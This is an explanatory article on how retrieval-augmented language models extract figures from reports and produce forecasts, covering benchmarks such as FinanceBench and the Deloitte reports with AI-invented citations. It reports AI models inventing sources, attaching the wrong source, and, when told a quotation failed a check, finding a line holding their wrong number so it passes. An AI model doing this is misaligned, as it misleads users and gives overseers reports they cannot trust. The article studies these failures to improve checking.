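# Forecasting quantities with language models that read documents, and how far the forecasts can be trusted

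## How a language model gets from documents to a forecast

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text one fragment at a time. People increasingly use such models to forecast. Some forecasts are probabilities that an event will happen, and others are quantities, such as a country's electricity use in 2027 or a company's revenue next year. Forecasts of quantities nearly always start from past values, which are found in statistical reports, company filings and scientific papers. The system therefore has to read documents as well as forecast, and an error in either step affects the final number.

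A language model working from memory alone is an unreliable source of past values. Its training text contains little or nothing from after a date called the *knowledge cutoff*, and what it learned from earlier text may be incomplete or wrong. When it lacks the facts, it may still produce a fluent, specific and false statement, called a *hallucination*. One kind is the *invented source*, a cited document that does not exist. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a model cannot point to the passage that supports an answer, even when the answer is right. The usual remedy is a *retrieval-augmented pipeline*, which searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to the model before the model answers.

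Suppose a grid planner wants to know how much electricity a country's data centres will use in 2027. She has a folder of forty reports, two of which are relevant. In one, the energy ministry estimates that the country's data centres used 10 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2022. In the other, the grid operator estimates that they used 14 TWh in 2024. She is asking about a *parameter*, meaning a quantity with a defined unit, scope and date. Many later errors occur because the unit, scope or date changes along the way and nobody notices.

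### Finding the right passage

Forty long reports may not fit into a model's input. Even when they do, accuracy tends to suffer because models make poor use of material in the middle of a long text. The software therefore splits each report into passages beforehand. The simplest method cuts every few hundred words, with some overlap, even in the middle of a thought. This is a hazard for figures, because the heading "electricity use, TWh" can land in one passage and the number 14 in the next.

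Yeh, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *KohakuRAG*, divided each document according to its own structure instead of cutting it blindly. They built their system for the WattBot 2025 Challenge, a contest in which software answered about 300 technical questions from 32 documents on the energy use of AI. The system stored each document as a tree of sections, paragraphs and sentences, with 24,565 sentences in all, so that when it found a matching sentence it could also retrieve the paragraph around it. Tables have to be written out as text for a model to read them. Yue, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling and Analyzing How to Efficiently Extract Information from Hybrid Long Documents*, compared ways of doing this for tables in company reports. The model's answers fell within 1% of the true figure 64% of the time when plain spaces separated the cells, and 45% of the time with web-page markup, probably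 because the markup made the tables longer and forced the software to split them more often.

Next the software turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of several hundred numbers. A separate model, trained for this job, produces the lists in such a way that passages on similar subjects get lists pointing in similar directions. It does the same to the planner's question. The software then measures the angle between the question's vector and each passage's vector, usually by its cosine:

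cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The passages with the highest values, perhaps sixteen of them, go on to the next step.

Searching by similarity of subject ranks the two sentences the planner needs highly, but it also ranks highly sentences about data centres' water use or about data centres in a neighbouring country. Keyword search, the older method, matches exact words, so it handles names and codes well but misses paraphrases. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the two rankings. Yeh and colleagues also had a model rewrite each question in several ways before searching, because a search for "PUE" may miss a passage that spells out "power usage effectiveness".

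Giving a model more passages does not reliably make it more accurate. Yue and colleagues found that the share of answers within 1% of the correct value rose from 48% with one retrieved passage to 64% with three, then fell to 59% with seven. Their model could take in only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. When Yeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models from 2025, some did slightly better with more passages and others slightly worse.

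Newer systems let the model decide whether to search again, what to search for and when to stop. This helps when the first search was bad, but the model can also stop at the wrong time. Tang and colleagues note that a bad search is hard to notice because the user just gets a weaker answer. Scoring only the final answer does not show whether the search missed a relevant passage or the model ignored one it was given.

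### From a passage to a record

*Extraction* means taking a figure that a document states, with its unit, date and definition. A careful pipeline has the model fill in a form instead of writing a sentence. The form used by Yeh and colleagues had fields for the answer in words, the value alone, the source documents' IDs and an explanation, plus a flag for "not enough evidence". When the model set the flag, the software fetched more passages and tried again.

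Energy research has a fuller example of what such a form should hold. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the electricity that one AI task uses. Each row holds the value and unit as published, the conversion to a common unit, any range and its type, the period, and the table, figure or section where the value appears. Five more fields record what the estimate counts: the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, cooling and other building loads, and the manufacture of the hardware. Bahi then checked every row against its source. The record of which document and passage a number came from is its *provenance*, and without it nobody can repeat the check.

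For the planner's two figures, the records would look like this (all of it invented):

| Field | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Value and unit | 10 TWh | 14 TWh |
| Period | calendar year 2022 | calendar year 2024 |
| Kind of figure | estimate of past use | estimate of past use |
| Definition | commercial data centres only | commercial data centres and companies' own server rooms |
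| Source | energy ministry, p. 31, footnote 4 | grid operator, p. 12 |

The two figures use different definitions. Suppose the 2022 figure would have been 12 TWh under the grid operator's wider definition. Without the definition row, the form would still show two numbers in the same unit, and every later step would treat them as comparable.

Such mismatches are common. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text question to its Gemini assistant, or 0.10 counting only the chips that do the computation. Published figures for a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of around a hundred, and Bahi attributes most of the spread to differences in what researchers counted and what they treated as one unit of work. When an estimate omits cooling and the building's other electricity use, Bahi multiplies it by 1.13 and stores the factor so that readers can change it.

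Yeh and colleagues sorted the errors in 2,583 answers from their seven models. About three quarters of the answers were fully correct. Of the errors, 27% were refusals to answer although the evidence was there, and 24% were right answers with the wrong source attached. Another 22% were wrong values that looked plausible in context, which works out at about one answer in eighteen overall. Mistakes in converting units made up under 2% of errors. The figure to worry about is therefore the neighbouring one, from the wrong year or the wrong definition, more than the garbled one. (Researchers have measured reading errors on company filings too, with a question set named FinanceBench.)

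### Three ways to reach 2027

A *projection* is a stated value for a date whose true value nobody yet knows. Once a system has the records, it can produce a projection in three quite different ways, and the resulting sentence, such as "about 23 TWh in 2027", can look the same whichever method it used.

The easiest way for a language model to produce a forecast is to extract one that is already in the documents. Real collections contain many. For example, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, expects the electricity use of the world's data centres to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). A model that gives 950 TWh as its answer for 2030 is only repeating the IEA's forecast.

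A user can check a copied forecast by opening the report and comparing the number, the year and the scenario. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) projects data centre electricity use in 2035 under several scenarios, from about 700 TWh if AI adoption disappoints and the industry runs into bottlenecks to more than 1,700 TWh if adoption takes off. A record that keeps the number but omits the scenario makes a conditional projection look like a prediction. How good the forecast is depends on the agency's assumptions and track record, not on the model that copied it. Forecasters also disagree widely because their methods, data and scenarios differ. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) advises analysts to state which scenario a chosen figure belongs to and to defend the choice against the alternatives. A pipeline that returns the first forecast it finds also chooses a scenario, but gives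 no reason for the choice.

The model can also state a number of its own. Given the two records, it might write "22 TWh", followed by a paragraph on cloud investment and new grid connections. The planner can check the records, but she cannot recompute the step from them to 22, which took place inside the model. The model's paragraph is weak evidence of where the number came from. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting with language models, describes research on models' internal activity in which many forecasts were largely settled before the model had written out any reasoning. The model's stated confidence is also a poor guide, since it correlates only weakly with accuracy. For now, she can look for contradictions by rephrasing the question, asking for 2026 and 2028 as well, or adding up forecasts for each region to compare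 with the total. Contradictions are a bad sign, but consistent forecasts can also be wrong. Beyond that, the only real evidence of whether to trust the forecast is how accurate the same system's earlier forecasts were.

In the remaining arrangement, the model supplies inputs to an explicit formula and ordinary software calculates the result. Every input is recorded, so anyone can redo the arithmetic or change an input and see how the result changes. If the documents don't settle an input's value, the model can propose a *prior distribution*, which is a probability distribution for a quantity, set before the data at hand are used. If the model's distribution put growth mostly between 5% and 20% a year, the planner would get a range of roughly 16 to 24 TWh for 2027 instead of a single figure.

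The formula is still an assumption. If use grows by a constant percentage, the planner's two figures give 23.2 TWh in 2027, but if it grows by a constant 2 TWh a year, they give 20 TWh. Neither report has evidence for choosing between them, and a visible formula only lets people see the choice and argue about it. I would still prefer a visible formula to the hidden step, at least for a planning decision.

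### What a 2 TWh misreading does to the forecast

Take the constant-percentage formula and the figures as first read, 10 TWh in 2022 and 14 TWh in 2024:

yearly growth = (14 / 10)^(1/2) − 1 = 18.3%

use in 2027 = 14 × 1.183³ ≈ 23.2 TWh

Now put both years on the grid operator's definition, so that the 2022 figure becomes 12 TWh:

yearly growth = (14 / 12)^(1/2) − 1 = 8.0%

use in 2027 = 14 × 1.080³ ≈ 17.6 TWh

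A 2 TWh reading error led to an error of about 5.5 TWh in the forecast, even though the arithmetic was correct. The misreading more than doubled the growth rate, and the formula then applied that rate three times.

The forecast for 2027 is 14 × (14 / 10)^(3/2), where the exponent is the number of years projected divided by the number of years between the two readings. A larger exponent makes a misreading of the earlier figure matter more. If that figure had dated from 2019, the exponent would have been 3/5 and the same misreading would have mattered much less. Projecting further increases the error, and by 2030 the two versions of the forecast are 38.4 and 22.2 TWh. The forecast is most sensitive to the most recent figure, which is both the starting point and part of the growth rate. If the 2022 figure were correct and the 2024 figure should have been 12 instead of 14, the forecast for 2027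 would drop by more than 7 TWh.

Published estimates of the electricity used by the world's data centres contain the same trap. In a 2024 report, the IEA estimated that "data centres, cryptocurrencies, and artificial intelligence" together used about 460 TWh in 2022, a passage reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* attributes the full 460 TWh to data centres. For 2024, the IEA gives 415 TWh for data centres alone. A pipeline that paired the two numbers would calculate that use was shrinking by 5% a year, and the constant-percentage formula would then give about 305 TWh in 2030. The IEA publication with the 415 TWh estimate has a central projection of 945 TWh for 2030.

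Better records of where the 460 TWh figure came from would have caught this error. The IEA's *Data Centres and Data Transmission Networks* gives a separate estimate for 2022 of 240 to 340 TWh, which excludes cryptocurrency mining (about 110 TWh) and the networks that carry data between sites. The agency also reports average growth of 12% a year over the five years to 2024. Working back from 2024 at that rate gives about 330 TWh for 2022, which is inside the range and far below 460. Published estimates disagree even when they use the same definition. The table in Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* lists one research group's estimate of 350 to 500 TWh for 2021, above the IEA's range for 2022.

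### Testing a forecast

A single number for 2027 doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. A *prediction interval* gives a lower and upper bound and the probability that the true value lies between them, such as "between 16 and 25 TWh, with 90% probability". Whether one interval contains the outcome is little evidence about whether the stated probability is right, so forecasters are judged on many intervals. The share that contain the true value is called the *coverage*. If a system's 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time, they are too narrow. Coverage that matches the stated probability is one form of *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen.

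Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives enormous ranges nine times out of ten, and an absurd range that misses the tenth time, will have perfect 90% coverage. Researchers therefore prefer a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster its best average score when it reports what it really believes. Such rules reward forecasts for being narrow as well as calibrated. One version, for intervals, penalizes width and adds a further penalty for each miss.

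Forecasts can be scored only once the outcomes are known, and waiting for 2027 is slow. A *backtest* is quicker because it asks for forecasts of past dates, whose outcomes are already known. The planner could remove every report published after 2022 and ask the system to forecast the 2024 figure. The danger is *leakage*, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches the model before it makes the forecast. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through the inputs from leakage through the model's training. A 2025 report left in the folder would leak through the inputs, and so would a 2022 figure that the ministry had quietly revised later. Removing reports does not prevent leakage through training. If the model's knowledge cutoff falls in 2026, its training text may well have contained the 14 TWh figure, and telling the model to forget it does not remove it.

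A *live test* avoids that problem because the forecasts are recorded before the outcome exists. It is slow, and each question can be used only once. Forecasting systems can still retrieve bad evidence in a live test. Xu and colleagues cite a live benchmark whose organisers documented systems retrieving fabricated web pages.

The planner needs different evidence to check the extracted figure and the projection. She can check the extracted figure this afternoon by reading the footnote on page 31 of the ministry's report. Nobody can check the projection until the 2027 data come out, and until then the best available evidence is the system's record on other questions. Showing that one is right does not show that the other is. If a building boom took the country to 23 TWh in 2027, the forecast of 23.2 TWh would be close, but the 10 TWh it was based on would still be wrong.

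## Reading figures from company reports: FinanceBench

Researchers have tested extraction on a large scale with company filings. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file a yearly report (the 10-K), quarterly reports (the 10-Q) and short notices of important events (the 8-K) with a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A 10-K can be 250 pages long, and it gives the same quantity many times, for different years, quarters and divisions.

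In 2023 Islam, Kannappan and colleagues published FinanceBench, a set of 10,231 questions on 40 companies and about 360 of their filings. Each question comes with an answer, the supporting text and its page number. For example, one question is about Boeing's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022, and the answer is $63,078 million.

Two annotators copied up to 18 standard figures, such as revenue and net income, from each company's main financial statements for 2015 to 2022. A program turned these into 7,983 questions about printed figures or ratios, which make up most of FinanceBench. Other annotators with finance backgrounds wrote 1,323 questions about particular filings. For each of 37 companies, they also answered 25 general questions, such as whether it had paid a dividend in the last year. A senior analyst checked 10 to 20% of each annotator's work every week.

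FinanceBench tests numerical reasoning as well as extraction. Islam and colleagues classified 8,908 of the questions and found that 28% asked only for information in the filing, while 66% also needed calculation or a comparison of numbers. A FinanceBench score therefore doesn't separate errors in reading figures from errors in arithmetic.

### Finding the page and reading it

For their main experiment, Islam and colleagues drew 150 questions, 50 from each group, and checked every model's answers by hand. They varied how much of the searching the model had to do. These are the results for GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models:

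| What the model worked from | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search index covering all the filings | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| A search index covering only the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| The whole filing | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The page or pages with the evidence | 85% | 15% | 0% |

Even when given the right page, the model failed on 15% of questions because of errors in reading or reasoning. The 66-point gap between the first row and the last comes from failing to find that page. Limiting the search to the right filing closed 31 points of that gap, so nearly half of it came from failing to pick the right document out of hundreds of similar ones. The other 35 points came from missing the right page within the right document.

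The split is rough, because the scores depended on small details of the set-up. GPT-4-Turbo's score on whole filings fell from 78% to 25% when the researchers put the question before the filing instead of after it. They also had to truncate filings that were too long for the model.

In forecasting, a wrong answer is worse than no answer, because a forecaster can see that a figure is missing but may put a wrong one into the formula without noticing. GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 each got 19% of the questions right using the same shared index. GPT-4-Turbo mostly declined to answer when its search failed, while Llama 2 gave wrong answers to 70% of the questions.

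### AFIE, an early remedy

Yue and colleagues designed a pipeline for this problem when models could take in only a few pages at a time. They called it Automated Financial Information Extraction (AFIE), which one version of their paper shortens to AIE. It has four steps:

1. *Segment.* Software splits the report, then merges short neighbouring pieces so that a table stays near the paragraph that explains it.
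2. *Retrieve.* A similarity search picks the segments closest to the requested item.
3. *Summarise.* The model reads the first segment and writes down whatever bears on the item, then revises that summary as it reads each further segment.
4. *Extract.* A final prompt has the model take a single number from the summary.

The researchers tested the design on reports from 18 companies. With the running summary, 64% of answers were within 1% of the true figure. Summarising every segment separately and merging the results was faster, but only 54% of answers were that close.

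The wording of the request mattered more. When the system searched for "revenue" alone, 34% of its answers fell within 1% of the true figure. Adding the company's name raised this to 47%, and adding both the company and the period raised it to 64%. Intel's report for the quarter that ended on October 1, 2022 shows why the period is needed. Its revenue line lists $15,338 million for the latest three months, $19,192 million for the same three months a year earlier, $49,012 million for the latest nine months and $58,496 million for the same nine months a year earlier.

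AFIE has a weakness that its accuracy figures don't show. Its last step works from the summary, not the report, so if the summary omits the words "nine months", that step can't recover them. Models that can read whole reports have made segmenting less necessary, but any pipeline that extracts from its own notes has the same problem.

### How current models do

On FinanceBench, a model can now do almost as well when it has to find the right pages as when it is given them. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini tools to search a collection, look for words inside a document and open it at a chosen line, and let it repeat these steps until it had an answer. It answered 92% of the 150 questions correctly, compared with 94%, or three more questions, when it was given the right pages. With the tools, it used about 115,000 tokens per question, roughly the length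 of one whole filing.

This test was easier than the one in 2023 because the system searched 84 filings instead of about 360. The questions have also been public for three years, so a recent model may have been trained on some of them. I think the 92% is good evidence that a model with proper search tools can find the right page, but weaker evidence that it could do so in a company archive of ten thousand near-identical documents.

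A cheaper search still fails often. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports, which he had kept offline to prevent leakage into training. His pipeline searched once per question and passed on five passages. These were insufficient for 575 questions, nearly a fifth of the total, and on those the models averaged 12.0% correct. With sufficient passages they averaged 77.9%. (Spörer gives 19% as FinanceBench's best result, but that was the score with the shared index.)

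Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 88.4%, counting only questions for which the search had worked. Human annotators scored 82.8%, but they had to find the pages themselves, so the comparison favors the models. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded most of the answers, including its own. Scores on such tests depend heavily on the rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 91.6% when the University of St. Gallen announced the first version of the benchmark, but it scored 76.6% in the 2026 version, after Spörer had revised the questions and grading instructions.

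Models miss more figures when asked for many at once. In *LEDGER*, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026) gave whole annual reports to four models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, found 91.4% of figures when asked for one at a time, but 77.2% when asked for all 31 together. Questions that span several years are also harder, which is a problem for forecasting because a forecast usually needs a series. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on SEC filings and found that accuracy dropped by 18.60% when questions moved from a single document to one company's filings over several years. Mismatched years were among the typical errors. The questions ask for analysis as well as figures, so misreading doesn't explain the whole drop.

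Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, argue that current models have largely saturated the tests of financial data extraction. They built a benchmark of full investor tasks instead, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2% and their own system 56.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led another test of analysts' work, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), with 65.40% in late October. Neither score is a good measure of reading alone. The claim of saturation seems fair for the strongest models on clear questions about a single filing, but it is not true of the small models that an organisation might run on its own machines. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, gave ten such models three pages at a time, one of which usually held the answer, and their accuracy ranged from 17.1% to 82.7%.

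### How a figure goes wrong

**Wrong fiscal year.** Many companies' fiscal years differ from the calendar year. FinanceBench names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, so a year that closed in January 2023 is fiscal 2023, although eleven of its months fell in 2022. A retailer may well call the same year fiscal 2022. Only 2 of 20 models answered correctly when Spörer asked for revenue growth from the 2023 report of Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender. He blames several tables with different fiscal-year conventions. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a different benchmark from the one of the same name by Zhang and colleagues, gives an automatic zero to work that uses the wrong year or mixes fiscal with calendar years.

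A model can copy a figure correctly but mistake its unit. If a table headed "in thousands" lists revenue as 4,812,300, the revenue is $4.8 billion, but a model that assumes millions will record $4.8 trillion. Moslonka and colleagues tested four models, one of which made scaling errors so regularly that it got 15.0% of single figures right, while the others got 85 to 91%. Indian reports often use crores, or tens of millions. Reading crores as millions makes a company look ten times too small, which is much easier to overlook than an error of a factor of a thousand. Spörer found that 12 of 20 models correctly reported the 2022 revenue of Tata Consultancy Services, whose table uses crores.

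Companies sometimes restate a figure in a later report. For example, a company might report revenue of $4.8 billion for 2023, then sell a division. Its next report might give 2023 revenue as $4.3 billion, without that division, so that readers can compare it with 2024. Both figures are genuine, but a pipeline that takes 2023 from the older report and 2024 from the newer one can calculate a fall that never happened. FinanceBench, LEDGER and Nandula's test do not count this error separately. Moslonka and colleagues warn that their own answer key may contain restated values, in which case a model could read the page correctly and still be marked wrong.

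A table in a chapter on one division may be headed simply "Revenue". Spörer found that both his human annotators and the models mistook such figures for company totals. Nandula's models averaged 79.2% on current figures from the main statements and 46.0% on figures for segments. Even the answer key can be doubtful. Spörer's key for Unilever's 2021 segments lists five areas of strategic growth, which only 2 of 20 models gave. But the passages also named the three divisions on which Unilever formally reports, and an analyst could reasonably have answered with those.

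**Mistaking a company's forecast for a result.** An earnings announcement may give last year's revenue as $4.8 billion and, a page later, management's forecast of $5.2 billion for this year. If the record contains only "revenue, 5.2, this year", a later projection will treat that forecast as a reported result. The "kind of figure" row in the grid planner's form is there to prevent this. I know of no count of how often models make this mistake, but they have many chances to, since FinanceBench alone draws on 29 earnings reports.

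**Lost row and column labels.** Scanned reports can lose their table headings when software converts them to text. Without its headings, Intel's revenue line is four numbers, with nothing to show which is the quarter's. Moslonka and colleagues converted page images to text by machine and had people compare about 1,150 of the resulting tables with the originals. The digits were nearly always right, but only 81.5% of the tables had their contents correctly aligned, so checking only the digits would have missed most of the errors.

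The mix of errors is different outside finance. In the contest on the energy use of AI, Yeh and colleagues traced under 2% of errors to unit conversion, whereas scale and unit errors made up 57% of the wrong answers that passed Nandula's automatic checks. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only errors that passed the checks, and the models differ. But layout probably explains part of the gap. A technical paper tends to print the unit beside the number, while a filing often prints "in millions" only once, at the top of a table. For 30 of Nandula's questions, the page with the answer had no such label.

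### Checks and what gets past them

The most common safeguard is to make the model quote its source. Nandula required the model to give a value, its scale, a page number and the line containing the figure. Software then checked that the model had been shown that page, that the quotation matched the page word for word, and that the value appeared in the quotation. This stops a model from making up a number and citing a real page for it.

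Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers to answerable questions still passed every check, as did 5,293 correct ones, so about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. For the best model, the share was about 5%. In 30% of the wrong answers that passed, the model had quoted the right line but taken the figure from another period or column. For example, one model quoted a line from a Bank of America filing and reported −2,874 instead of the answer key's 3,145, which came from the same line.

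Sending failed answers back for a second try raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and significantly increased that number for four models. A model told that its quotation doesn't match can find a line that contains its wrong number. Nandula suggests also making the model quote the column heading and the unit statement, an untested change that would directly target the most common errors.

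Unit rules work best when ordinary software applies them. The model copies the scale as printed, a program does the multiplication, and a separate check flags any figure several times larger or smaller than the previous year's. That check misses a scaling error repeated in every year. A strict output format can also help. The model that got 15.0% of single figures right in LEDGER reached 65.5% on the harder task of extracting all 31 figures, where the required format suppressed its scaling error.

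Arithmetic can also be used to check figures taken from accounts. In Intel's latest quarter, revenue of 15,338 minus cost of sales of 8,803 gives the printed gross margin of 6,535. If a model took only cost of sales from the nine-month column, the subtraction would fail. If it took all three figures from that column, the subtraction would work (49,012 − 27,646 = 21,366), but the "quarterly" revenue would be more than three times too high. The check therefore catches a single misplaced number, but not a set of figures that all come from the wrong column or year or are all in the wrong unit. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026) describes a related finding from a study of bookkeeping, in which models produced plausible figures but tied them to the wrong source documents.

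A second reading by another person or model can catch some of the remaining errors. Spörer reviewed the model answers that the grader had marked wrong and corrected 82 entries in his own answer key, 67 of them incomplete and 15 unsupported by the report. But two readers working from the same damaged table may well make the same mistake, so the second should start from the original page. Having one model reason at length before it answers is a partial substitute. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, this halved the wrong answers that passed, from 112 to 56 per thousand questions. It also made the models generate 8 to 67 times as much text, and one model reached its limit on generated text so often that its accuracy fell.

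How much checking is worthwhile depends on how many figures the forecast uses. The grid planner can check her two figures by hand. Someone filling a database with thousands has to rely on the automatic checks for most of them, and should check by hand only those that affect the forecast most, starting with the latest year.

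## Invented references in consultants' reports to governments

In 2025, two governments published reports by Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, that cited books and papers that did not exist. In both cases, Deloitte staff had used language models on the references. One report reviewed part of Australia's welfare system, and the other projected the health workforce of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador ten years ahead.

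### Australia's welfare review

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software for penalising people on unemployment payments who miss their obligations. Deloitte had to compare the software's code with the law and official policy. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives.

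Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, report that Christopher Rudge, an academic, found the errors. On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of them, which the department later released. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It had also cited a 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist, and an article by Terry Carney that existed under another title. According to the journalist, Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify a principle of software design, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

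Five days later the journalist asked about a court case, in an enquiry that DEWR also released. Deloitte had quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a set of orders that has no such paragraphs. The case number it gave belongs to an unrelated migration case.

Deloitte explained how the errors arose in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. At the end of the project, its staff had asked a model to shorten a summary of the court case. They had also given a model their full source list and draft citations, and told it to complete and format the citations in a set style. They used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house system built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. People reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. Formatting references is riskier than it looks, because a model that has to complete a partial citation may well invent plausible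 details.

This account fits some of the errors better than others. DEWR staff marked each reference "Accurate" or "Review required" in a table that also lists Deloitte's replacements. One of the Crawford books was replaced by a chapter she had co-written, in a book from the same publisher and year, so a model could have garbled a real reference. The Adams article, supposedly about social security and behaviour, was replaced by one from a different journal and year about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. It is hard to see how formatting could have turned one into the other. More likely, somebody needed a source for a claim that was already in the report. A critic quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* similarly concluded that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source".

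DEWR staff had checked the footnotes before publication, but only for formatting. On 1 July they sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers. That check would not catch an invented book cited without a link.

On 8 September the department asked for the final instalment back, and Deloitte refunded A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original price. The department also complained that it had approved a language model only for analysing computer code, and that nobody had told it AI was behind the false references. Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes in the corrected report, which appeared on 3 October. Deloitte also added a disclosure of AI use, but in its list of changes it mentioned only the code analysis, not the formatting that had caused the trouble. Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October and admitted that staff had not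 followed proper review processes. The report was replaced again on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The department and Deloitte both maintain that the recommendations did not change. None of the errors in the journalist's two enquiries concerned a statistic. DEWR staff marked the references to the department's own caseload data as accurate, but their notes cover only whether each source exists and has the right title and date, not whether Deloitte copied the figures correctly.

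### Newfoundland and Labrador's staffing plan

The second report, the Health Human Resources Plan, was itself a forecast. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador announced a C$1.1 million contract for it in *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023), but ended up paying nearly C$1.6 million. The plan came out in May 2025 with ten-year projections for 21 health occupations and more than 100 recommendations, according to the government's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025). The provincial health authority called it a "blueprint" for hiring.

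A local news outlet found the false references six months later. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or did not appear to. Two of them supported claims about cost:

- Deloitte wrote that incentives to recruit and keep staff save money in the medium and long term, and cited a cost-effectiveness study of a programme to retain rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, one of the supposed authors, told The Independent that her team had never done such a study and had never had the financial data for one.
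- Deloitte also wrote that local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author of the paper cited, said that it "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

Another citation, for a claim about respiratory therapists' stress during the pandemic, linked to a real journal article on a different subject.

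According to CTV News, Deloitte's Canadian arm said that AI "was not used to write the report" and that staff had used it selectively "to support a small number of research citations". The firm promised to correct the citations and stood by its findings. It had not said whether it would refund any money when The Independent published *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* in late November 2025. The province's accounting regulator later dropped a complaint because Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that had signed the contract, was not registered with it.

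The health department told Ricochet and The Independent in 2026 that the plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, and that the false citations had not affected the model. That is plausible, since a projection of how many nurses there will be need not use a claim that local recruitment is cheap, but the department had bought the plan. The false citations are a bigger problem for the recommendations, which include better pay and local recruitment campaigns, because the plan cited the false papers as evidence that measures of this kind save money. The measures may still be sensible, but a planner who wanted to know how much they would save could not consult the cited papers, because they did not exist.

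### Three ways a citation can fail

In most of these cases the source did not exist. A source can also exist but not contain the cited figure or claim, as with the article in the respiratory therapists' citation. Or it can contain the figure as a forecast that the person citing it then reports as a measurement.

A reader could easily make that last error with the Newfoundland plan. VOCM, a local radio station, reported that the plan projects staffing through 2032 from 2022 numbers and did not use the actual numbers for 2023 to 2025. Anyone who copied the plan's staffing level for 2024 would be citing a forecast, even though 2024 was over before the plan came out.

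Document search helps most in preventing citations of sources that don't exist. A model without search follows a legal scholar's name with a likely title, publisher and year, but doesn't check that the book exists. Books seem to be a particular weakness. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* reports that about 62% of the journal articles GPT-5 cited in one set-up could be fully verified, but only 36% of the books. In a retrieval-augmented pipeline, the model only has to copy a title or link, and ordinary software can reject any citation of a document that was not retrieved.

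Checking whether the document supports the sentence is much harder. A search returns pages on the right subject, but the model may write its sentence from memory or from a different page, then attach the most closely related link. Some systems did this in the contest on the energy use of AI.

Forecasts are even harder to check, because the number does appear in the source. A program that looks for "950" in the IEA's report will find it, but won't detect that the model has left out the word "expects" and so stated a forecast as a fact. Giving the model search may make this error more common, since recent reports on energy or staffing contain many projections.

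Search doesn't entirely prevent invented sources either. The plan was still on the government's website when The Independent published its findings, so a search system could have found the references to nonexistent papers in a genuine government document and repeated them.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

Researchers have measured, mostly in medicine, how often real documents cited by language models fail to support the claims they are cited for. *SourceCheckup*, a 2025 test of medical answers, was an early attempt. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarizes its finding that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models with retrieval.

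*OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave AI agents unsolved biomedical questions, then checked whether the documents they cited existed and whether they supported the claims. Almost all the citations were to real documents, except that one model invented some, mostly clinical-trial numbers. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Both judges were language models that read only the title and abstract, so they could have underrated papers whose evidence was in a table in the full text.

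Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results, did no better. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of them, all on medical questions. Software compared 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them and found support for 47.1%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

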